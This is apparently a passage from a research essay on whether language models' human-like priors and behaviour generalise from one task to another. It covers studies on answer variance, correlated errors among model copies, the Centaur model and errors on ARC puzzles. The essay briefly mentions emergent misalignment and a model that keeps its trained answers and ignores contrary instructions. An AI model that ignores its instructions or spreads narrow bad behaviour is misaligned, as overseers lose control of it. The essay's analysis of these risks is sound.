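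Both connections depend on the model's weights when training starts, so the experimenter must elicit the prior from that version of the model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested successive versions of two OLMo 3 models during pretraining, using prompts in which a superficial pattern, such as the answers 1, 2, 3, conflicted with the real task. The 32-billion-parameter model often solved the real task, but it could suddenly lose this ability as pretraining continued. Chan, Chen and colleagues, in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, offer a theory of why in-context learning can appear in training and later fade. Post-training can change the prior again, as it did in Flan-PaLM and in the Qwen models whose fit to different kernels changed when Akata and colleagues trained them on curves.

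The prompt might correctly predict which rule a model would learn but not how widely the model would apply it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained two models to show four behaviours under a fixed system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The further those instructions were from the model's default persona, the less the behaviour spread to other contexts, though the strength of this relation varied between data sets. Such spread is also central to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly well beyond that task.

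### An experiment that would test the connection

None of these studies elicits a prior, trains the same model on ambiguous data and compares the result with people's answers. An experiment that did so could run as follows:

1. Write 40 small tasks in which the examples fit two rules, with test questions on which the rules disagree. Some could use shapes with invented names, and others purchase orders in which price and safety always agree.
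2. Have one group of people answer the test questions with all the examples in view. Have another group learn from feedback over many trials and answer from memory.
3. Put the same examples in a model's prompt, in several wordings and orders, and record how often it follows each rule. Also ask the test questions without any examples, to find out which rule it favours anyway.
4. Fine-tune separate copies of that model on each task, with several random seeds, until they fit the examples. Then ask the test questions with no examples in the prompt.
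5. Check whether the tasks on which the model matched people in context are also the ones on which it matches them after training.

The people who answer from memory are the fairer comparison for the fine-tuned copies, since neither can look back at the examples. The researchers should also vary the number of training steps, because a forecast that is accurate after ten steps may be wrong after a thousand.

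The tasks on which the model does not match people in context are essential. Suppose it matches people in context on 20 of the 40 tasks. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

| In context | Tasks | Match after training, result A | Match after training, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Does not match people | 20 | 6 | 14 |

In result A, an in-context match raises the chance of a match after training from 30 to 90 per cent, so the model's in-context behaviour is a useful predictor. In result B, it raises the chance only from 70 to 75 per cent. A researcher who had fine-tuned the model only on the 20 matching tasks would have found 15 successes in result B and might well have concluded that the human-like prior had carried over into training. But the fine-tuned model would have matched people on most of the tasks whatever it did in context.

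The experiment is feasible with open models, since Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned 18 of them for a related purpose. To make it relevant to the hospital, the researchers would start from a post-trained model and add a version that learns from reward. In that version, they would record how often the model tried each rule before receiving any reward for it, because failure to learn a rule the model never tried would reflect limited exploration rather than a bias in gradient descent.

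## Matching the average person without matching how people differ

Suppose a psychologist asks 100 people how often an unfamiliar coin will land heads. Half answer 90 per cent and half answer 10 per cent, which gives a U-shaped histogram. Everyone might expect a biased coin but have no idea which way it leans, so each person picks a side at random. Alternatively, fifty people might be certain that it favours heads and the other fifty that it favours tails.

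The groups respond differently as soon as they see some flips. After three heads in a row, everyone in the unsure group thinks the coin is more than 99 per cent likely to be the heads-biased one (0.729 / 0.730). In the divided group, fifty people still expect tails, because they were already certain and no evidence can change their minds.

A model that answers 90 per cent half the time and 10 per cent the other half reproduces the histogram exactly, but it resembles everyone in the unsure group and nobody in the divided group. GPT-4's coin chains in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* matched people only on such a pooled histogram. The human priors for the six category types also pool many participants.

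### Chains that pass through different people

If the people in a transmission chain have different priors, even the pooled result may reflect neither the mix of priors in the group nor their average. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can happen because the learners with the strongest biases have a disproportionate influence.

Suppose one learner in ten is certain of hypothesis A, while the other nine have no preference between A and B. The average prior probability of A is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each learner in a chain passes a single digit to the next, which is a 1 with probability 0.01 if the learner holds A and 0.99 if the learner holds B. The learners without a preference therefore adopt the previous learner's hypothesis 98 per cent of the time, while the certain learners always adopt A. If the learners come in random order, the chain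 moves from B to A with probability 0.118 and from A to B with probability 0.018. In the long run, the proportion of learners who hold A is 0.118 / (0.118 + 0.018), or 87 per cent.

With a less informative digit, which is a 1 with probability 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B, the same learners produce a chain that settles at 56 per cent, close to the average prior. Navarro and colleagues also find that the size of the distortion depends on how much each learner passes on and who else is in the group. They conclude from simulations and an experiment with people that the method becomes untenable for measuring priors when individual differences are large. They expect large differences to be common because memory, attention and past experience affect which hypotheses come to mind.

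Differences between people can distort the human results that models are compared with. In the function-learning chains, rising lines could have dominated largely because a few people strongly expected them. A model's chain avoids this distortion because it uses the same weights at every step. If the two chains agree, the model may resemble only the participants with the strongest expectations. The amoeba experiment avoided this problem by keeping each chain within one participant, though the researchers still pooled the results afterwards.

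### How much narrower the models' answers are

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined four data sets in which a model predicted a real person's answers from a description of that person. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the model's predictions by that of people's answers. The table gives the median ratio and the share of questions on which the model's predictions varied less than people's answers. It also compares the model's accuracy with that of a predictor that always guesses the other participants' average answer. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition differs between data sets.

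| Data set | Model | Spread relative to people | Questions with narrower spread | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (18 studies) | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 94.7% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 (long survey) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 83.7% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 92.4% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| ANES (political survey) | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 50.0% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

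The models varied much less than people, except for GPT-3 on ANES, which covers only four questions. On another 28 outcomes in SocSci210, the model gave the same answer for every participant.

Even good predictions should vary somewhat less than people's actual answers, because people are partly inconsistent. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 per cent of the variance in their differences from the average persisted. A forecaster who knew every stable opinion but could not predict the random variation would therefore produce a spread about √0.61 = 0.78 times the human one. GPT-4.1-mini's spread was well below that, at 0.58 times the human one.

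The average answer was more accurate than the model in all four data sets. The comparison favors the average because it comes from other people's answers to the same question, none of which the model saw. But it does show that a predictor can score over 70 without knowing anything about the person. Across 133 Megastudy questions, the size of GPT-4.1's errors also correlated at 0.71 with the size of the errors made by a predictor that knew only the average answer. I expect a fairly high correlation for almost any predictor, though, because questions on which people disagree are harder for all of them.

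The same lack of variety appears when the answers are words. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) compares models with 106 people who each had a minute to name words beginning with F. The researchers prompted 34 models, in 45 configurations, to imitate each person, giving the person's age, education and number of correct words. The people produced 476 different words, 201 of which came from only one person. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words over 106 attempts, 73 of which appeared only once. Newer models were often less varied. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort produced 158 different words, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110 and Gemini 3 Pro produced 73. The study covers only one letter in one language, but the gap is large.

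### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 based on one sentence. For example, "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests Mike has little skill, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests he has a lot. The model answered each question 20 times at a temperature of 1. People's ratings for sentences with "only" averaged 4.31, but the model gave the top rating all 2,400 times. In a follow-up with some of the sentences, its answers hardly varied at any temperature from 0 to 2.

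Raising the temperature helps only if the model already assigns some probability to other answers. If it assigns a probability of 0.99999 to a rating of 5 and the rest to a rating of 4, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the share of 4s to only 0.3 per cent.

Even a model with more variable answers would vary in a different way from a group of people. The variance of a group's answers has two parts:

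total variance = variance between people's own averages + average variance of one person's repeated answers

Running one model many times with the same prompt estimates how much a single respondent's answers vary, but not how much people differ from one another. A thousand runs give a very precise estimate of that respondent's average, but they don't add any respondents. A researcher who treats them as a thousand participants will be far too confident about how people in general would answer.

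Language models trained only to continue text may reflect how opinions divide, because they learn from the writing of many people. GPT-3's nearly human spread fits this idea, though four questions are too few to show that post-training narrowed later models' answers. Even if a model's probabilities were exactly right, separate runs would be samples from everyone's pooled answers. They would not show which answers to different questions belong to the same person, or how that person would react to new evidence.

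### Giving the model a person to imitate

Researchers have tried to restore the missing variety with personas, which describe the person the model should imitate. To measure how well this works, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and the predicted answers. They then squared the correlation between the remainders, so a model that cannot tell people apart scores zero.

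In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 scored 0.1 per cent with an empty persona, 2.2 per cent with demographic details and 4.4 per cent with the person's full record from earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored below 4.4 per cent with the full record. The small gain is real, because the score almost vanished when the researchers swapped predictions between participants. But these scores are far below the maximum. In Twin-2K-500, the maximum is the 61 per cent of variance that persisted over time, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.3 per cent.

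Most stable differences between people are specific to particular questions. Someone might like jazz and dislike cilantro more than most people do, but a general description of them is unlikely to mention either. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered about 10 per cent of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. The model did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on most others, perhaps because the personas contained more relevant information.

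Missing information is probably not the whole explanation. In Twin-2K-500, a simple regression on the same survey records scored 15.4 per cent, about three times the model's score. But unlike the model, the regression learned from other participants' answers to each question, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model's failure to use the records.

Interviews provide richer descriptions. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents from material that included two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. On a comparable measure in Twin-2K-500, predicting the average answer for everyone scored 93 per cent, while the model scored only 89. Park's team used different questions, and their agents may well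 have captured something personal, but we can't conclude that from the 85 per cent without knowing how the average answer would score on the same questions.

Fine-tuning a model on people's answers can restore the spread of its predictions without matching the right answers to the right people. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning raised the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. Yet the share of variance the model explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent, and the correlation between its average answers and people's fell from 0.77 to 0.59. For GPT-4.1-mini in Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning cut the share explained from 5.7 to 0.5 per cent. These were only two attempts, and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 followed instructions less well, so better training might give better results.

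The gains from fine-tuning also did not carry over to new studies. After supervised fine-tuning on 170 of the SocSci210 studies, Qwen2.5-14B scored 7.6 per cent on those studies but 0.7 per cent on 40 others, where GPT-4o-mini scored 1.8 per cent without that fine-tuning. Loo and colleagues' high figure for Gemma 7B does not contradict these results, because a model can predict the share of people who give each answer without distinguishing one person from another.

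### Rare responses and shared errors

A model can closely match people's average behaviour and still leave out the rare responses that prevent an accident. Suppose 3 per cent of a hospital's staff would stop an order for half-price supplies of doubtful safety. If 100 employees see the order and decide independently, the probability that at least one of them stops it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. A model that always gives the typical response approves the order every time, although it differs from the staff's average approval rate by only 3 percentage points.

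Models seem to lose the less common responses first. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the numbers that GPT-4 and people chose in a guessing game. Both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose other numbers much less often than people did. The paper also reviews 21 recent simulation studies. Fewer than half assessed variance, and most of those found less of it in models than in people.

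Using many copies of one model also adds the risk that they all err at once. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of erring on a task, they will almost certainly not all err, whereas 1,000 copies of a model could have a 1 per cent chance of all erring together.

| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
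| Chance of no errors | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 50 errors | practically zero | 1% |

A test of one person and one copy would show the same error rate. But a hospital that can correct 50 bad orders a day will be able to handle the people's errors almost every day, while the copies' errors will exceed its capacity about once in a hundred days. Having a second copy check the first doesn't help, because two of these copies both err with probability 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for two independent people.

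The example is extreme. Copies in actual use receive different orders and instructions, which will stop some errors from spreading to all of them. People also share errors, for instance when they all rely on the same misleading memo. If each of n workers errs with probability p, and the errors of any two workers have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the number of errors = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

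With 1,000 workers and p = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to about 32. The danger can therefore arise even when the copies' behaviour is far from identical.

Using several different models should reduce the correlation, but possibly not by much. When Qiu and colleagues drew each simulated participant from a randomly chosen model, the groups produced an average of 179 words beginning with F, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. For an average pair of models, 74 per cent of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, compared with 90 per cent between Anthropic's models. This evidence is indirect at best, because two models can list the same common words and still make different mistakes with a hospital's orders.

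### When the typical response is the right target

For some purposes, a model needs none of this variety. Ahn and colleagues point out that a study estimating a population average does not have to reconstruct each person. Wu and colleagues accept less varied agents for questions about central tendencies, and mention a simulation in which segregated neighbourhoods emerged even though the agents were fairly alike. The hospital doesn't want a faithful sample of human buyers either, since that would include careless and dishonest ones. If nearly all competent buyers would make the same choice, a model that makes it every time improves on them.

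The model still has to get the typical response right. GPT-4.1's average answers in the Megastudy differed from people's by 8.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which may be acceptable for a pilot study but not for a close decision. When people are divided, though, the average may not be typical of anyone. For example, the answers of the people who were certain about the coin average 50 per cent, although none of them believes that figure.

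The hospital buyers who would stop the doubtful order may be a minority and still be right. The designers would then have to train the model to follow the most careful buyers, because the average buyer approves the order. Even then, all copies of the model could share a blind spot, so the hospital would need to limit how many orders they can place before someone outside the system checks them.

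## Whether agreement on some tasks carries over to others

A model that matches people on one task under many prompts may still differ from them on another. Researchers can test this directly by establishing agreement on one set of tasks and then measuring it on a different set. The largest such test used Centaur, a language model that psychologists trained on the choices of more than 60,000 people in laboratory experiments.

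### How Centaur learned to predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and each choice they made. The resulting data set, Psych-101, holds 10.7 million choices from tasks such as gambling, memory, planning and learning from feedback. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict these choices. They kept its original weights fixed and trained added weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Only errors in predicting people's choices counted during training.

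They score a model by its average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/N) Σ log p(choice)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made, and the sum runs over all N choices. Lower is better. Certainty about every choice would score 0, and an even guess between two options scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with unmodified Llama and with cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

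| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants in familiar experiments, Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama. It also predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

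These scores come from predicting each of a person's choices from their earlier ones. In a harder test, Centaur played some of the experiments itself, with its own earlier choices as the history. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did.

Centaur also reproduced some of the differences between people. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. The player then picks an alien on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Some people return to a spaceship that led to treasure. Others work out that treasure after an unusual flight is a reason to take the *other* ship next time. Centaur's simulated players included both kinds and mixtures of the two, more variety than most models in the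 previous section showed.

### How far the new tests were from the training data

The new cover story replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets. Psych-101 contained the spaceship version, which had the same decision structure and differed only in wording. The cognitive model was at a disadvantage because its settings came from the spaceship experiment. But when Da Pelo and colleagues fitted a similar model directly to other participants in a two-step experiment, it still scored only 0.59 on new participants.

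The test with a new number of options used three slot machines. Psych-101 had no experiments with exactly three, but it had some with two and some with more than three, so the test was closer to interpolation than to extrapolation.

Logical reasoning was further from the training data, since Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept it out of Psych-101, although they included problems about probability and causes. The test questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, and fine-tuning on the other experiments improved the score from 1.92 to 1.65 (lower is better). This is real transfer, but the starting score was poor. A score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of 19 per cent for the person's answer. Questions in that admission test usually have five options, and guessing evenly among them would score 1.61. The comparison is unfair to Centaur if participants also gave answers with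 more possible values, such as estimates of their own results. Still, beating Llama does not by itself show that Centaur predicts people well in this domain.

Binz and colleagues report good fits on six kinds of experiment that were absent from the training data, including moral decisions and economic games. Some of the six, such as category learning with natural materials, resemble experiments in Psych-101. Moral decisions and logic probably differed most from the training data. But even in those experiments, the researchers had written down the situation, listed the possible answers and left out irrelevant details.

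### What remains when the instructions change

*Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes three changes to Centaur's input: removing the task instructions, removing all the context, and giving misleading instructions. People could not do the tasks properly with any of these changes. Neuroscience News reports that when the instructions told Centaur to choose option A, it kept picking the answers that had been right in training.

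This finding changes how we should interpret the magic carpet test, because a model that understands the task will do well when the story changes, but so will a model that barely uses the story. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the instructions in a way that should change the answer.

A model could predict people fairly well without using the instructions because people are consistent. Suppose participants repeat their previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A program that knows nothing about the task, and always gives the previous choice a probability of 0.8, scores

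−(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.50

which is about as good as Centaur's score on the carpets. The 80 per cent is invented, but the example shows that a good NLL is compatible with complete ignorance of what the participant is trying to do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a related suspicion.

The simulations in which Centaur played alone partly answer this objection, because it had no human choices to copy. A program that only repeated its own choices would probably not have matched people's earnings and exploration. Centaur's failure to follow one contrary instruction shows that training can outweigh an instruction, but it doesn't show that Centaur never uses instructions. The hospital would still have a problem if its purchasing model learned from years of past orders and was then told to stop buying from a supplier. A good record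 of predicting past buyers would not guarantee that the model would follow the instruction.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism behind it. Any serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if its training data contained it. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour rather than a unified theory of cognition.

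Matching the mechanism behind human behavior can matter even to a psychologist who only wants predictions, because it helps to predict cases outside the data. A limit on human memory, for example, still applies when the list gets longer. An article in Science (2025) reports that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. Centaur therefore agreed with people on ordinary memory experiments without having the memory limit that shapes human performance on harder ones.

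Orr and colleagues also point out that no one tested people on the text versions of the tasks that Centaur reads. The original participants often saw pictures and worked under time pressure, so part of any difference or agreement between Centaur and people could come from converting the tasks to text. This objection is good and easy to test. Their objection to the model's size is weaker. They calculate that the model is 14 million times larger than the data, but using their own figures, the ratio is about 22,000 when both are measured in bits. Fine-tuning also adjusted only about 105 million weights, or ten for each choice in the data, and testing on new participants guards against simple memorization.

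Orr and colleagues note that Binz and colleagues had already softened their main claim. In the 2024 preprint, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but in the published paper they emphasize prediction and using such models to guide theories.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to quantify the missing mechanism with a framework that combines three scores between 0 and 1. Centaur gets 0.96 for matching human performance on the two-step task, 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers and 0.17 for sharing the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people. The combined score is 0.42, with mechanisms counting for half. Centaur keeps information available between the two decisions, but it lacks the human limit on memory, does not adjust its weights after each reward and does not explicitly calculate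 where each spaceship in the task is likely to go.

The total depends on judgments about which mechanisms matter and how much. Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30 per cent and got totals from 0.32 to 0.51, but they did not vary the list of mechanisms. The separate scores are more useful than the total, because they show that behaviour can match almost perfectly even when it arises in very different ways.

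Da Pelo and colleagues also argue that Centaur's fit is easy to reproduce. They gave five ordinary language models a file of information about the two-step task and got scores between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. But the file listed which aliens would give treasure on each trial, which no participant knew before choosing. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards, two of the models' scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, which is practically guessing. Their own control experiment therefore undermines the comparison. And with only 300 decisions per model, the lack of a significant difference between Centaur and the best of the five was weak evidence that they fit equally well.

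The same problem affects their comparison with brain scans. Binz and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning on choices also made Centaur's internal states better predictors of brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues asked ordinary models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions and found average correlations with real scans of 0.86 to 0.93. However, their instructions included an example of such a pattern, and they acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from the models reproducing it. The result shows that a high correlation can be easy to obtain, but it does not test Binz and colleagues' method, which decoded the model's internal states.

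### Wrong answers to harder puzzles

Most experiments in Psych-101 offer only a few options. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, building the answer cell by cell. The number of possible rules and answers is practically unlimited, though everything relevant is still on the screen.

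*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to these puzzles from over 1,700 people and two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B was run at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers.

For each wrong answer, the procedure was as follows:

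1. Start from a short program that carries out the correct rule.
2. Have a language model propose changes to a few lines of it, 15 times in all.
3. Run each changed program on the test grid.
4. Keep the program only if it produces the wrong answer that the person or model gave, with at most two cells different.

In one task, the rule was to colour the rarest shape red and every other shape blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red. Changing "rarest" to "rightmost" in the program for the rule reproduces their answer. The changed program also gets the first two examples right, but not the third.

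The table covers the 400 puzzles that both people and models attempted. The procedure can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers also applied it to correct answers. The "Extra shortening" column shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than the correct programs, minus the shortening found for correct answers. The last two columns give shares of the reproduced errors.

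| Solver | Correct answers | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening | Rule fits some examples | Rule fits all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% | 14 points | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 15 points | 34% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 15 points | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 21 points | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 25 points | 15% | 1% |

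People and models both tend to adopt rules that are too simple, and sometimes settle for a rule that explains only part of the evidence. The most common error for both is using the wrong feature, as with "rightmost". LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, or accepting the first solution that seems good enough.

About half of the errors have no such program, and those may follow different patterns. Even when a program reproduces a wrong answer, it may not be the rule the solver had in mind, because different programs can produce the same grid. When the researchers planted known errors, the procedure identified the type of error correctly in 76 per cent of cases.

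The shared tendency to oversimplify is weak evidence of a shared prior. Almost any solver that stops searching early will find rules that are too simple, and the shortening was greatest at GPT-OSS's lowest effort setting. A more specific human habit is to find a rule that fits the first examples but not the later ones. On the 56 puzzles where people and every model setting made errors that the programs could reproduce, only GPT-OSS at high effort clearly shared this habit. Across all the puzzles, the other two GPT-OSS settings also tended toward it, but Qwen did not.

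### The same kind of error and the same error

In the puzzle with the rarest shape, a model that coloured the largest shape red would make the same kind of error as people who chose the rightmost one, because both would have used the wrong feature. But their answers would differ, so anyone who expected the model to choose the rightmost shape would be wrong.

LeGris and colleagues mainly compare kinds of error, not how often a person and a model give the same wrong grid. They do report whether people and models fail on the same puzzles, which is necessary for making the same errors. The success rates of people and each model setting had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Random variation lowers all these correlations because each success rate is estimated from a limited number of attempts, but the higher agreement among models suggests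 that this doesn't fully explain the low agreement between people and models. A puzzle that most people find easy can therefore be hard for a model, and vice versa.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, using only counts of the operations that programs had gained or lost. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the two weaker settings of GPT-OSS, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for the two most accurate model settings, which is not reliably better than guessing. By this measure, the better models' errors look more human. But the measure is coarse. For example, it includes the fact that a program lost a step for finding the rarest shape, but not what the answer looked like.

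A stricter comparison would count how often a person and a model give the same wrong answer, and the benchmark should be how often two people do. If two people who both fail a puzzle give the same grid 20 per cent of the time, and a person and a model that both fail it match 18 per cent of the time, the model would be making largely human errors. At 3 per cent, the person and the model would share little beyond a tendency to oversimplify.

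In the hospital, both the buyers and the model might oversimplify their instructions. If the buyers tend to forget delivery times and the model tends to forget safety approval, a supervisor used to the buyers will check for delivery times instead of safety approval. But the supervisor can also catch the model's mistakes more easily, because people would seldom make the same ones. Low agreement therefore makes a model harder to predict from experience with people, but it can make human review more effective.

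### From similarity judgments to learning

Other studies start from simple similarity judgments, such as which two of three pictures belong together. A model's representations are aligned with people's if it treats the same things as similar. That could help it generalize, since a learner tends to apply what it has learned about one thing to others it treats as similar.

Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) examined 491 computer vision models in *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning*. Models that were highly aligned with human representations were good at few-shot learning, which means recognizing a new category from only a few labelled pictures. They also did better on unusual or difficult pictures. But the relation was U-shaped, since models with low alignment also did better than those with moderate alignment.

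Sucholutsky and Griffiths use information theory to explain why the curve can bend. For example, if a model agrees with people on half of all two-way comparisons, its judgments carry no information about theirs. If it agrees on 90 per cent, each judgment carries 0.53 bits. Agreement on only 10 per cent also gives 0.53 bits, because reversing the model's answers would produce 90 per cent agreement. Few real models are likely to disagree with people so consistently, and some may have found useful features that people don't use. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary. A moderately aligned model could even become a worse learner than one with hardly any alignment.

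A better design or more training data could improve both a model's alignment with people and its learning, so a comparison across models cannot show that one caused the other. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore changed the alignment directly by training a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments and using it to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people on other similarity tasks, including new judgments that ranged from fine distinctions to broad ones. They also became more accurate on several standard recognition tasks and on pictures unlike those in their training data. Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that human-like judgments on a simple task can improve behaviour on a different one.

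Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) applied the idea to values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their artificial agents chose among actions described in short texts and received rewards based on people's judgments of those actions, such as how ethical or honest they were. Agents whose judgments of similarity were closer to people's made fewer harmful choices while learning and judged unfamiliar actions more accurately. For example, an agent that has learned not to lie to a patient will also avoid hiding a diagnosis if it treats the two actions as similar. An agent that groups actions by shared words may instead avoid any action that mentions patients.

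### How far each transfer reached

The studies that went furthest from the original task did not measure how closely models resembled people. The vision studies mostly measured accuracy. After learning from human judgments, a model can label more pictures correctly and still fail on different pictures than people do, just as the models failed on different ARC puzzles. Wynn and colleagues came closer to measuring resemblance, because people's own judgments decided what counted as right. But their agents received those judgments as rewards throughout training, and the actions came from a prepared list.

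Centaur's tests did measure resemblance to people, and it carried over well to the carpet and slot-machine tasks, which differed only slightly from the training tasks. The logic task differed more, and there Centaur still matched people better than Llama did, but the match was poor. Because Centaur had learned from millions of human choices, its results show what such training can achieve, but are weaker evidence about an ordinary model that happens to match people on one task. Loo and colleagues' small model, also trained on human answers, stopped resembling people when a rule required the idea of a majority.

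Testing one model also cannot show whether agreement with people on some tasks predicts agreement on others. Researchers would need to test many models on both, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths did, but with human-like errors rather than accuracy as the outcome. They could measure how closely each of several hundred models matches people on curves and categories, then give the same models written purchasing cases with no list of options. If the models that match people best on curves also overlook the same things as people in the purchasing cases, that would be some evidence that laboratory agreement predicts agreement in open-ended settings. Researchers would have to control for general ability, since the most capable models might do well on both for that reason alone.

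## How well laboratory tasks predict what people do outside the laboratory

Psychologists have run a similar test on humans by giving large groups of people laboratory tasks and comparing the results with how the same people live. If such tasks predict little about people, we need a special reason to think they predict more about a language model.

### Curves that people extend too flatly

The best case for laboratory tasks is exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat a quantity that multiplies at a steady rate as if it grew by a steady amount. Suppose 1,000 people have an infection and the number doubles every three days. After 15 days there are 32,000 cases. Someone with this bias sees 1,000 new cases in the first three days, assumes the same increase every three days, and expects only 6,000.

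People make a similar mistake in function-learning experiments when they extend a quadratic curve too much like a straight line. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites experiments that found exponential growth bias with abstract numbers and with duckweed spreading across a pond. The bias appears even when people are paid for accurate answers, and among people with more mathematical training.

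Their own three online studies took place in the second half of March 2020, when infections in the United States were multiplying. In one study, participants estimated the national total for each of the past five days. The average estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7 per cent. As the earlier experiments would predict, participants got the shape of the curve wrong rather than simply underestimating the number of cases.

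In another study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Some first estimated the number on four intermediate dates, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173 per cent higher than those of people who answered immediately, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). In a separate study, a three-sentence warning about the bias also increased support (p = 0.019). Because the researchers assigned the help at random, this is good evidence that the bias affects attitudes. But the p-values don't measure the size of the effect on attitudes, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone stayed at home.

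Many people who underestimate exponential growth still support social distancing. In the survey *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, 39 per cent of students in Germany strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. But 83.7 per cent called a violation of social distancing in one scenario "not acceptable", so more than half of those who strongly underestimated the cases must have disapproved of the violation.

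Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, connect the bias to what people do with their money, arguing that it leads people to underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of an investment. Their earlier working paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, describes how a 1983 survey of about 4,000 American households measured the error. The survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, guess the total cost and then say what interest rate those payments implied.

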